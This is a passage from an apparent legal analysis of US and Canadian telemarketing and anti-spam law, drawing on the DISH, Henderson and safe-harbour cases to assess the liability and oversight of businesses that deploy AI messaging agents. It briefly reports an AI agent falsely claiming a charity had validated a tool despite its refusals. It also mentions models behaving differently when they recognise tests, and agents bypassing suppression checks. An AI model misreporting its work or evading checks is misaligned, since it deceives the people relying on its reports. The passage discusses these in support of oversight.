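The second reason failed because the trial judge had found that DISH knew it controlled the retailers and knew they were making unlawful calls. Easterbrook added that a large company that can hire sophisticated lawyers "is deemed to know basic principles of agency law". The third failed because DISH had counted the 18 months from the day it disconnected a customer, although the rule plainly counted from the last payment. The FTC Act leaves some room for mistakes of law, since a firm must have known or had reason to know that its conduct was unlawful, but not much when the text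 of the rule is clear.

### Thomas Krakauer's complaint

A private lawsuit in North Carolina dealt in much more detail with what DISH's own staff had learned. Thomas Krakauer had put his home number on the registry in 2003. In May 2009 a man who gave his name as Ken called to sell him DISH's service, and Krakauer complained to DISH.

According to the trial judge in *Krakauer v. Dish Network L.L.C.* (Eagles, 2017), DISH traced the call to Krakauer to Satellite Systems Network (SSN), one of its order-entry retailers. SSN admitted to using an old customer list. DISH understood that nobody had checked the list against the registry since 2003. DISH told Krakauer that a contractor had made the call and that DISH was not responsible. It told SSN to stop calling him but did not tell it to stop using the list. SSN kept calling Krakauer.

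That summer DISH signed an agreement with 46 state attorneys general, paying nearly $6 million and promising to investigate do-not-call complaints, monitor its marketers and discipline those that broke the law. Its contract with SSN already gave it the right to monitor, but DISH had never used that right to check whether SSN was obeying the do-not-call rules, and it did not start after signing the agreement. DISH's co-founder testified that the agreement had not changed how the company worked. In May 2010 a man named Richard Campbell made an almost identical complaint. SSN again admitted to using an old, unchecked list, and DISH again had one number removed, this time with advice to be cautious.

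A jury found that SSN had acted as DISH's legal agent and had made 51,119 illegal calls to 18,066 numbers between May 2010 and August 2011. It awarded $400 a call. Judge Eagles tripled this to $1,200, for a total of about $61 million.

DISH had argued that tripling the damages required proof that it knew of each illegal call. Eagles answered that this standard would be stricter than the one courts apply to wilful crimes, and unreasonable for telemarketing, which almost by definition involves a high volume of calls. She found DISH's violations wilful on two separate grounds. SSN had acted wilfully as DISH's legal agent, and so had DISH itself, because it "cared about stopping complaints, not about achieving TCPA compliance".

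The Fourth Circuit affirmed in 2019 in *Krakauer v. Dish Network, L.L.C.* Judge Wilkinson accepted both grounds but said the second required more than negligence. DISH's own conduct had to show indifference to continuing violations and a conscious disregard for the law. Judge Eagles had used the phrase "should have known", which sounds more like negligence, so the standard is not entirely clear even within this case.

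Other courts differ more widely. DISH relied on an Eleventh Circuit ruling that Eagles placed among the more demanding, while some judges ask only whether the defendant placed the call deliberately. Judge Valdez had used that looser test in an earlier ruling against Jerry Clark, the Terre Haute businessman in the unwanted-fax case. She found his conduct wilful but declined to triple the damages, because a marketer had talked a naive small business into the scheme.

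### What DISH did with complaints

DISH's compliance department did more than the Krakauer case suggests. Myerscough (2017) described its work in the government's case, *United States of America v. Dish Network LLC*. From 2006 the department recorded complaints in a spreadsheet, wrote to the retailer concerned and followed up every week. To catch callers who hid their identity, DISH ran what it called stings. A consumer who had complained agreed to buy the service with a credit card DISH supplied if the caller rang again, and the order then revealed which retailer had called.

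The department also ran a programme that scored sales calls, by 2009 on 45 criteria, such as whether the salesperson had described the price accurately and closed politely. DISH's managers coached retailers to keep their scores above 90 per cent, and sometimes took people with failing scores off the phones. But the programme did not check compliance with the do-not-call rules, and the department did not review the retailers' calling lists or call records. DISH could therefore know a lot about how a retailer spoke to people without knowing whether it should have called them. A deployer could easily repeat this mistake by scoring an AI agent's messages for tone and accuracy and never checking who receives them.

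DISH dealt with each complaint separately. In early 2007 it dismissed three retailers for do-not-call violations, but it took no disciplinary action against SSN after two stings identified it as a violator that February. One of DISH's own lawyers had written in 2005 that warnings without follow-through were risky, and that "Eventually, someone will try to use that against us." He favoured putting SSN on probation and dismissing it after one more violation. A month later DISH caught SSN again, and a manager told its owner to stop.

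By 2011 so many people had complained about SSN that DISH's legal department had a form letter for them, which it called the "standard go after SSN letter". The judge paraphrased the letter as "go away, it's not our problem, go after Satellite Systems", a line the FTC quoted in its advice to businesses on the case. DISH kept SSN as a retailer until 2013.

The compliance manager testified in Krakauer that investigating whether complaints were legitimate was "not my job". SSN forwarded the complaints it received to DISH and waited for instructions. The manager also thought that if a year passed without complaints about SSN, SSN must have been obeying the law. Eagles gave three reasons why this did not follow: most people who receive illegal calls never complain, DISH could not trace most of the complaints it did receive, and SSN's callers had at first told both Krakauer and Campbell that they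 worked for DirecTV, DISH's competitor.

Several DISH employees testified that monitoring the retailers was not feasible. Eagles did not believe them, partly because in 2009 a compliance firm had offered to audit DISH's marketers for $1,000 to $4,500 each. DISH had 76 order-entry retailers early that year, so auditing all of them at the highest price would have cost $342,000.

### The student-loan audits

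Firms further removed from the callers can also know about the calls. USA Funds, which owned billions of dollars in student loans, hired Navient to service them, and Navient hired debt collectors. Shyriaa Henderson, a borrower who had stopped paying, alleged that collectors kept calling her with recorded messages on a number she had never given them.

USA Funds audited the collectors every year, mainly to check that borrowers got the repayment options they were entitled to. The audits were not designed to test compliance with the TCPA, but those in 2000, 2009 and 2010 found calls to wrong numbers. USA Funds recorded these as "improper collection practices" and recommended corrective action. Navient kept using the same collectors, and USA Funds continued to receive loan payments.

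Nelson (2019), writing for a divided Ninth Circuit in *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.*, concluded that a jury could find that USA Funds had ratified the collectors' calls by accepting the payments. It could have done so with actual knowledge, if it knew how the collectors worked, or through wilful ignorance, if it knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate but did not investigate. Nelson also thought the evidence suggested that USA Funds had set up its chain of contractors to avoid knowing.

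Judge Jay Bybee dissented. A collector may search databases for a debtor's other numbers and may use an autodialler, but needs consent to autodial a number found in such a search. Bybee saw nothing in the audits showing that collectors had autodialled such numbers without consent. Some of the calls might have been to wrong numbers. USA Funds had also reported its findings to Navient and asked for corrections, which he thought was the opposite of ratifying. He called the majority's approach strict liability. According to Manatt's *Possibility of Vicarious Liability for Lenders*, the judges remained divided when they refused a rehearing. The majority's ruling sent the question of ratification back for trial without deciding it.

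The judges' underlying disagreement was about how closely a warning must match the violation. In *Hodgin v. UTC Fire & Security Americas Corp., Inc.* (2018), the Fourth Circuit took a narrower view than Nelson's. UTC and Honeywell made home-security equipment, which independent retailers sold by telephone. Honeywell had received early complaints that one retailer's callers were aggressive and posed as Honeywell employees. The court held that these complaints did not give Honeywell notice that the retailer was using recordings or calling numbers on the registry. When complaints about those practices arrived, each manufacturer looked into them, warned the retailer and ended its contract about eight months later. The court found that neither manufacturer had ratified the calls.

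### What could stand in for a legal agent's knowledge

Easterbrook's answer to DISH depends on a legal agent who knows something. Suppose the garden centre from the earlier example hires a calling service that uses AI agents. The service is probably its legal agent, so the law would treat the garden centre as knowing what the service's staff know. But software places the calls, so the staff may know nothing about them. If the garden centre runs the AI agent itself, there is no legal agent. The mistake-of-fact defence that failed for DISH could therefore become more plausible when software replaces human callers, which would be an odd result for the people who receive the calls.

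A court could avoid that result by treating any text an AI agent has processed as if an employee had read it. In the AI Village, an AI agent reported that Heifer International had validated the tool, despite the charity's refusals. If an employee had read those refusals and then made the same report, the law would normally treat the employer as knowing about them. It is hard to see why using software instead of an employee should put the employer in a better legal position.

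This analogy would attribute too much knowledge to the deployer. An AI agent may process thousands of pages before it sends anything, perhaps including the suppression list. If the deployer were treated as knowing everything in those pages, a large share of its violations would count as knowing, and the TCPA's distinction between ordinary and tripled damages would mean little. Courts seem more likely to ask what the deployer's staff had reason to know from the records they had. Stored logs, alerts from monitoring software and replies from recipients would all be relevant evidence, though not equally strong.

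A log of sent messages is weak evidence of knowledge on its own, because otherwise every deployer that kept good records would count as knowing about every violation. The log is stronger evidence once the deployer has a reason to search it. Eagles relied on the fact that "even a cursory investigation or monitoring effort" would have exposed SSN's calls, and searching a log takes far less effort than auditing an outside company. But DISH had also received years of warnings, so her reasoning would be harder to apply to a deployer that had received none.

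Alerts are more specific. A classifier is software that sorts messages into categories, for instance by flagging those that probably break a rule. The earlier example had 200,000 messages a month, of which 1,000 were violations. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other messages will produce 900 correct alerts and 3,980 false ones. Each alert has only an 18 per cent chance of being right, so an unopened alert is weak evidence that the deployer knew of that particular violation. The total is also hard to interpret, because the same classifier would raise 4,000 alerts in a month with no violations. Somebody has to open some of the alerts to learn what they mean. A deployer that opens none of them is in much the position that Nelson described, because it has reason to investigate and does not.

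Replies are the strongest evidence because the recipient states the problem directly, as Krakauer did. But many deployers will want the AI agent to handle replies too, so a complaint may never reach a person. An agent that apologises, removes the number and closes the matter automates DISH's complaint routine. Nelson's remarks about USA Funds' chain of contractors suggest that a court could hold this arrangement against the deployer, particularly if the deployer had no rule for passing complaints to staff.

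The disagreement over what "wilful" means would matter even more for unread messages than it did for DISH. If a plaintiff had to prove that the deployer knew each message was illegal, an unread message would almost never lead to tripled damages. If the plaintiff only had to prove that the deployer placed the call deliberately, a deployer that deliberately launched a campaign might face tripled damages every time. But it is debatable whether anyone deliberately placed a call when the AI agent chose the number.

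### The argument for not looking

Some lawyers drew an awkward lesson from Krakauer. Ellis & Winters' *61 Million Reasons to Carefully Oversee Your Third-Party Marketer* observed that companies might now avoid contracts that give them a right to monitor, since DISH's unused rights had counted as evidence of wilfulness. The same argument is available to the deployer of an AI agent:

1. Civil penalties and tripled damages depend on knowledge.
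2. Reading messages, running classifiers and keeping logs all create knowledge, or at least evidence of it.
3. A deployer that does none of these things risks only the basic damages.
4. It is therefore safer not to look.

*Henderson* is the best support for this. Much of the evidence against USA Funds came from its own audits, and the majority let the case continue even though USA Funds had requested corrective action.

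The third step is the weak one. DISH learned about SSN mostly from other people, including consumers, state authorities and a court that had ordered DISH to divert SSN's payments to satisfy a judgment, so it would have had that knowledge without any monitoring. DISH also could not have escaped imputed knowledge by not monitoring SSN, because SSN knew that its lists were unchecked. In Nelson, the lack of any system for ensuring TCPA compliance counted against USA Funds, so ignorance did not protect it either. The manufacturers in Hodgin followed up complaints and won.

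The argument also ignores the violations that monitoring prevents. Let f be the fraction of violations that remain when a deployer monitors. Let p be the chance that a court triples the damages for those, and q the chance that it triples them for a deployer that did not monitor. Tripling adds twice the basic amount, so monitoring lowers the expected damages whenever

f × (1 + 2p) < 1 + 2q

Under the assumptions least favourable to monitoring, damages are certain to be tripled for a deployer that monitors (p = 1) and never tripled for one that does not (q = 0). Even then, monitoring reduces damages if it prevents more than two thirds of the violations. If the chance of tripling is the same either way, preventing any violations reduces them. This leaves out the cost of monitoring, which for DISH's retailers was small compared with $61 million.

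The argument does hold for a firm that looks and then does nothing, which is roughly what DISH's lawyer warned about in 2005. It may also hold for an audit that turns up ambiguous signs of a problem the firm has little power to fix, as USA Funds could claim. A deployer can rarely claim that about its own AI agent, since it can suspend the agent within minutes. Honeywell spent months investigating a separate company that denied everything, and a court would probably be less patient with a deployer that spent eight months investigating its own software.

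Refusing to keep logs is also risky. SSN failed to keep proper call records, which made complaints harder to trace. Judge Eagles treated DISH's tolerance of this failure as further evidence against the company.

### One complaint, handled two ways

Suppose the garden centre gives its AI agent a spreadsheet of former customers and tells it to text them an offer every month. The spreadsheet is several years old, and 300 of the numbers on it are on the Do Not Call Registry. The exception for existing customers expired long ago. After the second round of texts, a woman replies that she is on the registry and asks why the garden centre keeps texting her.

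An employee who treats this as a single error apologises and deletes her number. The AI agent keeps texting the other 299 people, and six months later one of them sues on behalf of the whole group.

An employee who treats the complaint as evidence of a repeated fault also deletes her number, but then uses the log to trace it to the spreadsheet. The employee suspends the campaign, finds that nobody ever checked the list against the registry, and runs the check, which turns up the other 299 numbers the same afternoon.

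| | Delete one number | Check the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal texts before the complaint | 600 | 600 |
| Illegal texts in the next six months | 1,794 | 0 |
| Highest damages for the earlier texts, at $500 each | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Highest damages for the later texts, at $1,500 each | $2,691,000 | $0 |
| Highest total | $2,991,000 | $300,000 |

These figures are maximums and don't account for any defence based on the garden centre's precautions. A judge might well decline to triple the damages after a single complaint, since Eagles had two near-identical complaints and a long history before her. Even without tripling, deleting one number could leave the garden centre with a bill of up to $1,197,000.

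The two employees differ only in whether they look for a cause that also affects other recipients. DISH learned of such a cause in 2009, when SSN told it that the list was unchecked, but DISH did not ask who else was on the list.

Some complaints concern only one message, since an AI agent that writes each text afresh may garble a price once and never again. But a deployer can't blame a "rogue employee", as SSN could for its illegal calls, because its AI agent uses the same model, instructions and list for every message. When a complaint is about being contacted at all, a shared cause is likely enough that the deployer should check for one before closing the complaint.

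## What precautions regulators accept as reasonable

The damages in the garden centre example do not account for any defence based on the company's precautions. US law allows such a defence for do-not-call violations, but only if the firm had the precautions in place before the violation.

Regulators define acceptable precautions in two ways. A process standard excuses a violation if the sender took the prescribed steps, while an outcome standard allows failures up to a set rate. The TSR applies a process standard to do-not-call violations and relies mainly on an outcome standard for abandoned calls, in which the person who answers finds no salesperson on the line.

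### The do-not-call safe harbours

The TSR's safe harbour, set out in eCFR's *Abusive telemarketing acts or practices*, protects a seller or telemarketer that can prove six things about its routine business practice:

1. It has written procedures for obeying the do-not-call rules and has put them into effect.
2. It has trained its staff in those procedures, and any outside firm that helps it comply.
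3. It keeps a list of the numbers it may not call because someone has refused its calls.
4. It uses a process that prevents calls to numbers on that list or on the national registry, works from a copy of the registry no more than 31 days old, and keeps records of the process.
5. It monitors whether people follow the procedures, and enforces them.
6. The illegal call resulted from error, and not from a failure to obtain the information needed to honour a refusal.

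Because of the last condition, a seller cannot claim a violation was an error if it never arranged for its contractors to pass on the refusals they heard. The safe harbour also does not excuse a prerecorded sales call made without consent, or a call at ten at night.

The FCC's version, in Code of Federal Regulations' *Delivery restrictions*, covers calls to numbers on the national registry. It likewise requires written procedures, training, a list of numbers not to call, and a process that uses a copy of the registry no more than 31 days old, and the violation must result from an error. The firm must also buy its own access to the registry and not share the cost with others. There is no separate requirement to monitor and enforce compliance. The difference matters because private plaintiffs sue under the TCPA, while the FTC enforces the TSR. A firm like DISH, which scored its retailers' sales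 calls but not their do-not-call compliance, would fail the TSR's fifth condition, but a court applying the FCC's version would have to find a different fault.

### American Home Shield, Efinancial and DISH

In August 2024 American Home Shield, which sells home warranties, texted David Van Elzen to thank him for his interest. He said he had never visited the company's website, but somebody had entered his name, address and number in a form there. A forensic analyst found that Van Elzen had visited similar websites a few days earlier but could not establish that he had visited American Home Shield's, so the court refused to rule that he had consented.

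American Home Shield won in April 2026 under the safe harbour. *TCPA Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment Granted!* (Sandberg, 2026) lists the court's reasons. The company had a written do-not-call policy, a training manual that also applied to contractors, "rigorous training" for telemarketing staff, its own list of people who had opted out, software for avoiding mistakes, and a current subscription to the national registry. Its policy was to contact only people who had given consent, so any violation would have been an error.

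An earlier ruling was more generous to the caller. Efinancial, a life-insurance seller, called Kenneth Johansen twice in April 2020 after receiving an online request in his name. In its *Order Adopting Report and Recommendation* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington concluded that Johansen had consented, and that the safe harbour would protect Efinancial even if he had not. Johansen objected that the company had not bought or consulted the national registry before calling, as the rule requires. The court held that "substantial compliance" was enough, because Efinancial called only people who had asked for a quote. It also rejected his argument that an "error" must involve a breakdown in procedure, ruling that a mistaken belief that he had consented was sufficient.

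Other courts may not follow this ruling. Johansen was an unsympathetic plaintiff. He had filed about 60 TCPA lawsuits, and he answered detailed questions about his health before objecting during a call of about 26 minutes. Excusing a firm from consulting the registry is also hard to reconcile with a rule that limits how many days old the firm's copy of the registry can be.

DISH lost the same defence before its federal trial began. In December 2014, the judge counted 903,246 calls to people whose numbers were already on DISH's internal list, in a decision she later revised in part. She counted another 140,349 to numbers that one of its telemarketing contractors had marked "DNC". DISH's list was not a process to prevent calls, because it did not stop calls to the numbers on it. The list was also incomplete. Myerscough (2017), in *United States of America et al v. Dish Network LLC*, wrote that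 the company's failure to keep a proper list for all its marketing agents had led to millions of illegal calls.

The two successful companies had each acted on a single web form that may have been false. Their rule of contacting only people who had asked to be contacted limited the damage that one false form could do. A similar limit applies to an AI agent that writes only to people who have filled in a form. If the deployer lets the agent search the web for recipients, that limit is gone, and written procedures and training records are unlikely to make up for it.

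### The 3% limit on abandoned calls

Many call centres use predictive diallers, machines that ring several people for each available salesperson on the assumption that most will not answer. When more people answer than the machine predicted, some of them hear silence or a click. Under the TSR, a telemarketer abandons a call if it does not connect the person to a salesperson within two seconds of the end of their greeting. The rule prohibits this but excuses a sender that meets four conditions:

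- Its technology keeps abandoned calls to no more than 3% of the calls that people answer.
- It lets the telephone ring for at least 15 seconds or four rings.
- When no salesperson is free within two seconds, it plays a recorded message with the seller's name and telephone number.
- It keeps records that prove the other three.

Until October 2008, the sender had to keep abandoned calls within 3% of answered calls every day, in every campaign. The Federal Trade Commission's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2008) explains the change to a 30-day period. A dialler uses recent calls to predict how many people will answer, and in a small campaign chance alone produces large swings in the share of calls abandoned. A spike late in the day could put a firm over the limit with no time left to bring the average down. Small businesses, such as local newspapers with fewer than 5,000 people to call, had to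 set their diallers well below 3% or stop using them.

Suppose people answer 200 of a firm's calls a day, and the dialler abandons each with a probability of 2%. The firm expects four abandoned calls a day, and a 3% daily limit allows six. By chance alone, it will exceed that limit on about 11% of days. Over 22 working days, the chance of at least one illegal day is about 92%, although the dialler's underlying rate is well within the limit. If the limit applied to the whole month instead, the firm would expect 88 abandoned calls out of 4,400 and be allowed 132, which it would almost never exceed. These figures assume that calls are independent, and real spikes are probably worse.

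Consumer groups opposed the change, and several wanted no abandoned calls at all. They described older people who feared that a burglar or stalker was checking whether they were at home. One consumer argued that a 30-day period would let an irresponsible marketer break the law for a month. The Federal Trade Commission replied that the limit was still 3%, and that the recorded message and caller ID were meant to prevent such fears. It conceded that abandoned calls might rise modestly, since firms would no longer need a safety margin.

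The agency refused to let firms average their rates of abandoned calls across campaigns, which the telemarketing industry had wanted. A firm might abandon 2% of 10,000 answered calls in a wealthy area and 12% of 1,000 in a poor one. The combined rate is 2.9%, but a person who answers in the poor area is six times as likely to get a silent call. The FCC allowed such averaging at the time, but it too now applies the limit to each campaign separately.

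A deployer could borrow both ideas by measuring its AI agent's violation rate over a month and separately for each campaign. However, the 3% rule depends on the dialler automatically recording every abandoned call. Software can similarly count emails with no opt-out link or texts sent at night, but it can't reliably count false statements, so someone has to read messages to estimate their rate. The 3% tolerance also transfers poorly. A deployer that sends 200,000 messages a month would be allowed 6,000 violations. The FTC accepted 3% for a brief nuisance that a recorded message partly repairs, and it set no acceptable percentage for calling people who have refused calls.

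### Canada's due diligence defence

Canada's anti-spam law, in force since 2014, sets no fixed list of precautions. A sender escapes liability if it proves that it exercised due diligence to prevent the violation. This defence applies to email and to every kind of violation of the law, so it is broader than the American safe harbours. CAN-SPAM has no equivalent defence. In lawsuits brought under it by US states and internet providers, a court may reduce the damages if the sender had reasonable preventive practices, but the sender remains liable.

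In 2014, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) published guidance on what a compliance programme should contain. It lists eight elements: involvement of senior management, a risk assessment, a written policy, record-keeping, training, auditing and monitoring, a system for handling complaints, and corrective or disciplinary action. A small business can simply make one person responsible for compliance. The CRTC warns that having a programme may not be a complete defence, though a credible and documented one can help to prove due diligence.

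In 2017 the CRTC rejected a due diligence defence from Compu-Finder, a Quebec company that sold training courses by email, but reduced its penalty from C$1.1 million to C$200,000.

Two of the Canadian elements fill gaps in the TSR's list. A risk assessment would have made the garden centre consider, before its AI agent sent anything, what would happen if the agent wrote to people outside the list of 100. With a system for handling complaints, the garden centre would have discovered the problem with the old spreadsheet after the first angry reply. The openness of the standard is also a disadvantage, because a deployer cannot know in advance which precautions will be enough. But a court or regulator would probably ask whether the deployer had failed to take an obvious, inexpensive precaution, such as restricting a mailbox to approved addresses.

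### The oversight programme a court designed for DISH

DISH had ignored warnings for years, so when the government's case against it ended at trial in June 2017, the judge had to decide how others could verify its compliance. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of Illinois' *Order for Permanent Injunction* (2017) gave DISH 90 days to prove that it and its main retailers fully complied with the safe harbours and had made no prerecorded sales calls in the previous five years. If DISH could not prove this for its own telemarketing, it would be barred from making sales calls for two years. It would also be barred for two years from accepting orders from any retailer for which it could not prove this.

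DISH also had to hire a telemarketing-compliance expert within 60 days and carry out the plan the expert wrote. Twice a year for ten years, it had to send the government its call records, complaints, evidence of consent, and internal emails and chats about compliance. If the FTC and the four states had probable cause to suspect a violation, they could ask the court, without telling DISH, to approve an unannounced inspection. They did not need approval to pose as customers or suppliers to test DISH and its retailers.

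The order required DISH to warn a main retailer in writing within two days of when it knew or should have known that the retailer was not meeting the safe harbour conditions. If the retailer did not comply fully within 30 days, DISH had to end the relationship. Before the order, DISH had kept SSN in business by repeatedly warning it without ending the relationship.

The order left the plan to specify how many calls to listen to and how the expert should choose them.

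In August 2017 Myerscough amended the order at DISH's request. She changed the two days to two business days and limited the twice-yearly records to DISH's internal materials, because collecting records from thousands of small retailers would have been too burdensome. She also deleted a demand for "any other relevant" information as too vague. But she refused to limit the order to outgoing calls, because people who call the company may also ask not to be called again, and some retailers had disguised illegal robocalls as incoming calls by asking people to press 1.

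Some of these precautions suit AI agents. A deployer can imitate the undercover tests by adding its own addresses to the recipients, replying "please don't write again" in various wordings, and checking whether the messages stop. The test recipients should look ordinary, because language models sometimes recognise tests and behave differently. The judge's reason for covering incoming calls also applies to the AI agent's inbox, where most refusals will arrive. The 30 days do not transfer, because they gave a separate business time to reform, whereas a deployer that runs its own AI agent can suspend it the same day and investigate afterwards.

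### What a log must hold

The TSR had required firms to keep records since 1995, but in 2024 the FTC considerably expanded what they must keep. The Federal Trade Commission (2024) explained that investigators often could not find out who had called, obtain the call records, or connect a call with what the caller had said. For most calls, firms must now record both numbers, the date, time, duration and result, the caller ID shown, the seller, the product, and the script or recording used. Calls dialed by hand are exempt from some of this. Firms must also keep evidence of consent, a record of each refusal, and a note of which version of the national registry they used. An internet address with a time stamp no longer counts as evidence of consent.

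The retention period rose from two years to five, to match the time the FTC has to seek civil penalties. A seller may leave record-keeping to its telemarketer but must keep access to the records. Each missing or inaccurate record is a violation. The National Federation of Independent Business objected that a firm could face ruinous fines for logging calls in the wrong time zone. The FTC responded with another safe harbour, for temporary and inadvertent gaps in call records. To qualify, a firm must have procedures, training and monitoring, and must correct the gap within 30 days of discovering it.

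One industry objection is especially relevant to AI agents. A trade group argued that linking scripts to calls was unworkable because "well-trained telemarketers are able to deviate from scripts". Privacy advocates argued that such deviation makes a script poor evidence of what a caller said. The Federal Trade Commission agreed with them about oral consent, and required a recording of both the question and the answer.

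The instructions given to an AI agent are the nearest equivalent to a script, and they reveal even less about the final message. A useful log would therefore contain:

- the full message as sent, with the recipient, time and delivery result
- the instructions, model version and data the AI agent was using
- where the recipient's address came from, and the basis for contacting them
- the result of the suppression-list check, and when the list was last updated
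- who approved the message, if anyone did, and what that person saw
- any reply, and what the AI agent or a member of staff did about it

The TSR does not apply to email, so this goes beyond what the law requires of most deployers. But a deployer would need it to prove a defence, and it fits Ferguson's remark that audit trails tell the real story. Storage is no obstacle, since 200,000 emails a month at five kilobytes each take up about 60 gigabytes over five years.

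Firms must keep a copy of every unique prerecorded message they use in telephone calls, and the FTC extended this requirement to prerecorded messages made with cloned voices. It is unclear whether speech that an AI agent composes during a call counts as prerecorded. If it does, the firm must keep a copy of almost every call, because almost every one is unique. The rule also forbids anyone to use record-keeping lists for any other purpose, so a deployer should not let its AI agent search them for new prospects.

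### The safe harbour conditions applied to an AI agent

No court appears to have decided what the safe harbour conditions require when software writes the messages. The table gives a plausible equivalent for each condition and the main way that equivalent could fail.

| TSR condition | Equivalent for an AI agent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | Instructions for the AI agent, and rules for the staff who may change them | The AI agent does not follow the text |
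| Training | Tests before launch and after every change | The tests are too short or too easy |
| List of refusals | One suppression list for email, texts and calls | A refusal stays in an inbox nobody reads |
| Process to prevent contact | Sending software that rejects listed recipients | The AI agent finds another way to send |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Staff who read messages and can suspend the AI agent | Nobody opens the alerts |
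| Violation was an error | A fault the deployer had tried to prevent and did not know about | The deployer knew how often the fault occurred |

Training is the condition that changes most. A deployer usually cannot train the language model itself, and telling an AI agent the rules does not show that it will follow them. Read literally, the condition covers only the firm's staff and those who help it comply, so a deployer might satisfy it by training only the people who configure the software. That would defeat the condition's purpose, which is to ensure that whoever handles the calls can obey the rules. For an AI agent, tests are better evidence. They should include refusals in unusual wording, such as "lose my address", and incoming emails with planted instructions. Each test should also run over many emails, since the first few may be accurate, as they were in the AI Village. The deployer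 should repeat the tests when the supplier replaces the model, because this is like replacing the whole sales force.

The condition that the violation be an error is also harder to apply. Efinancial's staff sincerely believed that Johansen had asked for a quote. Suppose instead that a deployer launches an AI agent knowing from tests that it overlooks one refusal in 200, without fixing the fault. The deployer doesn't intend any of the resulting illegal messages, but it expects some. Every large call centre also expects some mistakes, so an expected failure rate cannot by itself rule out the defence. The deployer's response to the known fault seems more important. If sending software could have caught the overlooked refusals and the deployer did not install it, it would be hard to call the violations errors.

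AI agents compare best with human callers on the process condition, because the sending software can check every message against the suppression list. The check has to be outside the agent's control so that the agent cannot skip it. An instruction to consult the list is only a written procedure, which the agent may fail to follow.

### When a person should approve a message first

None of these American or Canadian rules requires a person to approve each message. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the risk. Let v be the chance that a message breaks the law, c the share of such messages a reviewer catches, d the damages for each, s the share of violations for which somebody actually makes the deployer pay, and r the cost of one review. Looking only at legal costs, approval pays when

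v × c × d × s > r

Suppose a text message that violates the TCPA carries damages of $500, a reviewer catches 90% of violations, one violation in ten leads to payment, and a minute of review costs 50 cents. If one message in 200 is illegal, a one-minute review saves 22.5 cents on average, which is less than it costs. If one in 20 is illegal, which is conceivable when an AI agent chooses strangers to contact, the review saves $2.25 on average and is worth its cost. The formula leaves out the annoyance to recipients, so a deployer that cares about them should have more messages reviewed than the formula alone would justify.

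It therefore makes sense to require approval only for certain kinds of message. First contact with a stranger is the clearest case, as the AI Village's operators also concluded. Others are messages to anyone who has complained, messages that promise a price or refund, and the first batch after a change of model or instructions. The sending software should hold these messages until a person releases them, because if the AI agent decides when to ask, the safeguard depends on the judgement it is meant to check.

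Current products mix the two approaches. OpenAI trained Operator, the web-browsing AI agent it released in January 2025, to ask before consequential steps such as sending an email, which leaves the decision about when to ask partly to the model. Claude has an optional setting that lets users choose whether it can send Gmail messages without asking.

Figures on how many people turn off approval for email are hard to find. The closest are for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to more than 40% among very experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they were partly replacing approval with supervision. This is reasonable for programmers, who can usually undo a bad change, but an email can't be undone once a stranger has read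 it.

Leaving approval on does not ensure that anyone reads the requests. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission requests. Those requests may have been harmless, or users may have got used to approving them without reading. A deployer can find out which by occasionally inserting a message that a careful reviewer would reject.

### Whether compliance programmes only produce paperwork

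Critics of process standards argue that firms will produce whatever documents the law rewards and otherwise carry on as before. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec, for example, argued in 2003 that internal compliance structures often fail to deter misconduct and may serve largely to make a firm look compliant and reduce its liability.

The telemarketing cases give her some support. By its co-founder's account, DISH's 2009 promise to the state attorneys general changed nothing in practice. The reasons reported for American Home Shield's victory are mostly its documents and training, and they include no figure for how many people it had texted by mistake. Efinancial won without having consulted the registry. Such evidence can show a court that a firm has a programme, but not whether the programme works.

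However, records can reveal a firm's violations as well as help defend it. The judge could count 903,246 calls to people on DISH's own list only because both the list and the call records existed. Her injunction also let investigators inspect DISH's premises and pose as its customers, so it did not rely only on DISH's own account. The objection therefore applies more strongly to policies and training certificates than to records that outsiders can compare with what recipients received.

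A pure outcome standard would avoid the paperwork, but it works only if failures can be counted. Firms can also manipulate the average, as the FTC feared when it kept applying the 3% limit to each campaign separately. And the standard gives a new deployer little guidance before it sends its first message.

The objection is more serious for AI agents because a language model can write a compliance policy, a training manual and a year of monthly monitoring reports in an afternoon. These documents are therefore worse evidence of effort than when a person had to write them. Courts and regulators would do better to ask a deployer for results that are harder to invent: how many messages its sending software blocked last month, which test refusals the AI agent missed, and how long the deployer took to suspend it.

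## Consent, refusals and limits on whom an AI agent may contact

Many rules in telemarketing and email laws concern the recipient, the channel or the number of earlier messages. Sending software can apply these rules and block a message without judging its text. They suit messages that no person reads before they are sent, because a program can compare an address with a list far more reliably than it can decide whether a sentence is misleading.

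### Consent first, or contact until told to stop

CAN-SPAM lets a business email strangers until they opt out. The opt-out method must keep working for at least 30 days after each email, and the sender may not charge for it or ask for personal details beyond an email address. The sender must stop within ten business days of an opt-out request.

The weakness of this model is the number of possible senders. The United States has about six million businesses with employees. If one in a hundred of them sent the same person one sales email a year, that person would receive about 60,000 emails, or 164 a day. All of these emails could be lawful, and the person would have to opt out of each sender separately. Finding addresses and writing something plausible has been enough work to discourage many small businesses from trying, but an AI agent makes both easy.

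Canada requires consent before the first commercial email. Consent can be express or implied, for example by a purchase in the previous two years or an enquiry in the previous six months. An email asking for consent counts as a commercial email too, so a business can't email strangers to ask for it. However, a business may write to an address that its owner has published conspicuously, without a notice refusing such messages, if the message is relevant to the owner's work. Compu-Finder, the Quebec training company, relied on this exception and failed. The exception is a problem for overseeing AI agents because an agent could meet its conditions more easily, by searching the web for published addresses and adapting each message to the recipient's job.

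If the rule requires consent, a deployer's software can reject any recipient for whom the deployer has no record of consent, even on first contact. The software has no similar record to check under an opt-out rule until the recipient has opted out. A record of consent can still be false, as the web form in David Van Elzen's name may have been.

### AI-generated voices after McLaughlin

American law applies the consent model to telephone calls in an artificial voice. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice that suggested they skip the state's primary, according to AP's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). On 8 February, the FCC ruled unanimously that the TCPA's restrictions on an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover current AI technologies that generate human voices.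 AI voices in robocalls remain legal with consent, so the FCC's press release (2024) overstated the ruling when it announced that they were now illegal.

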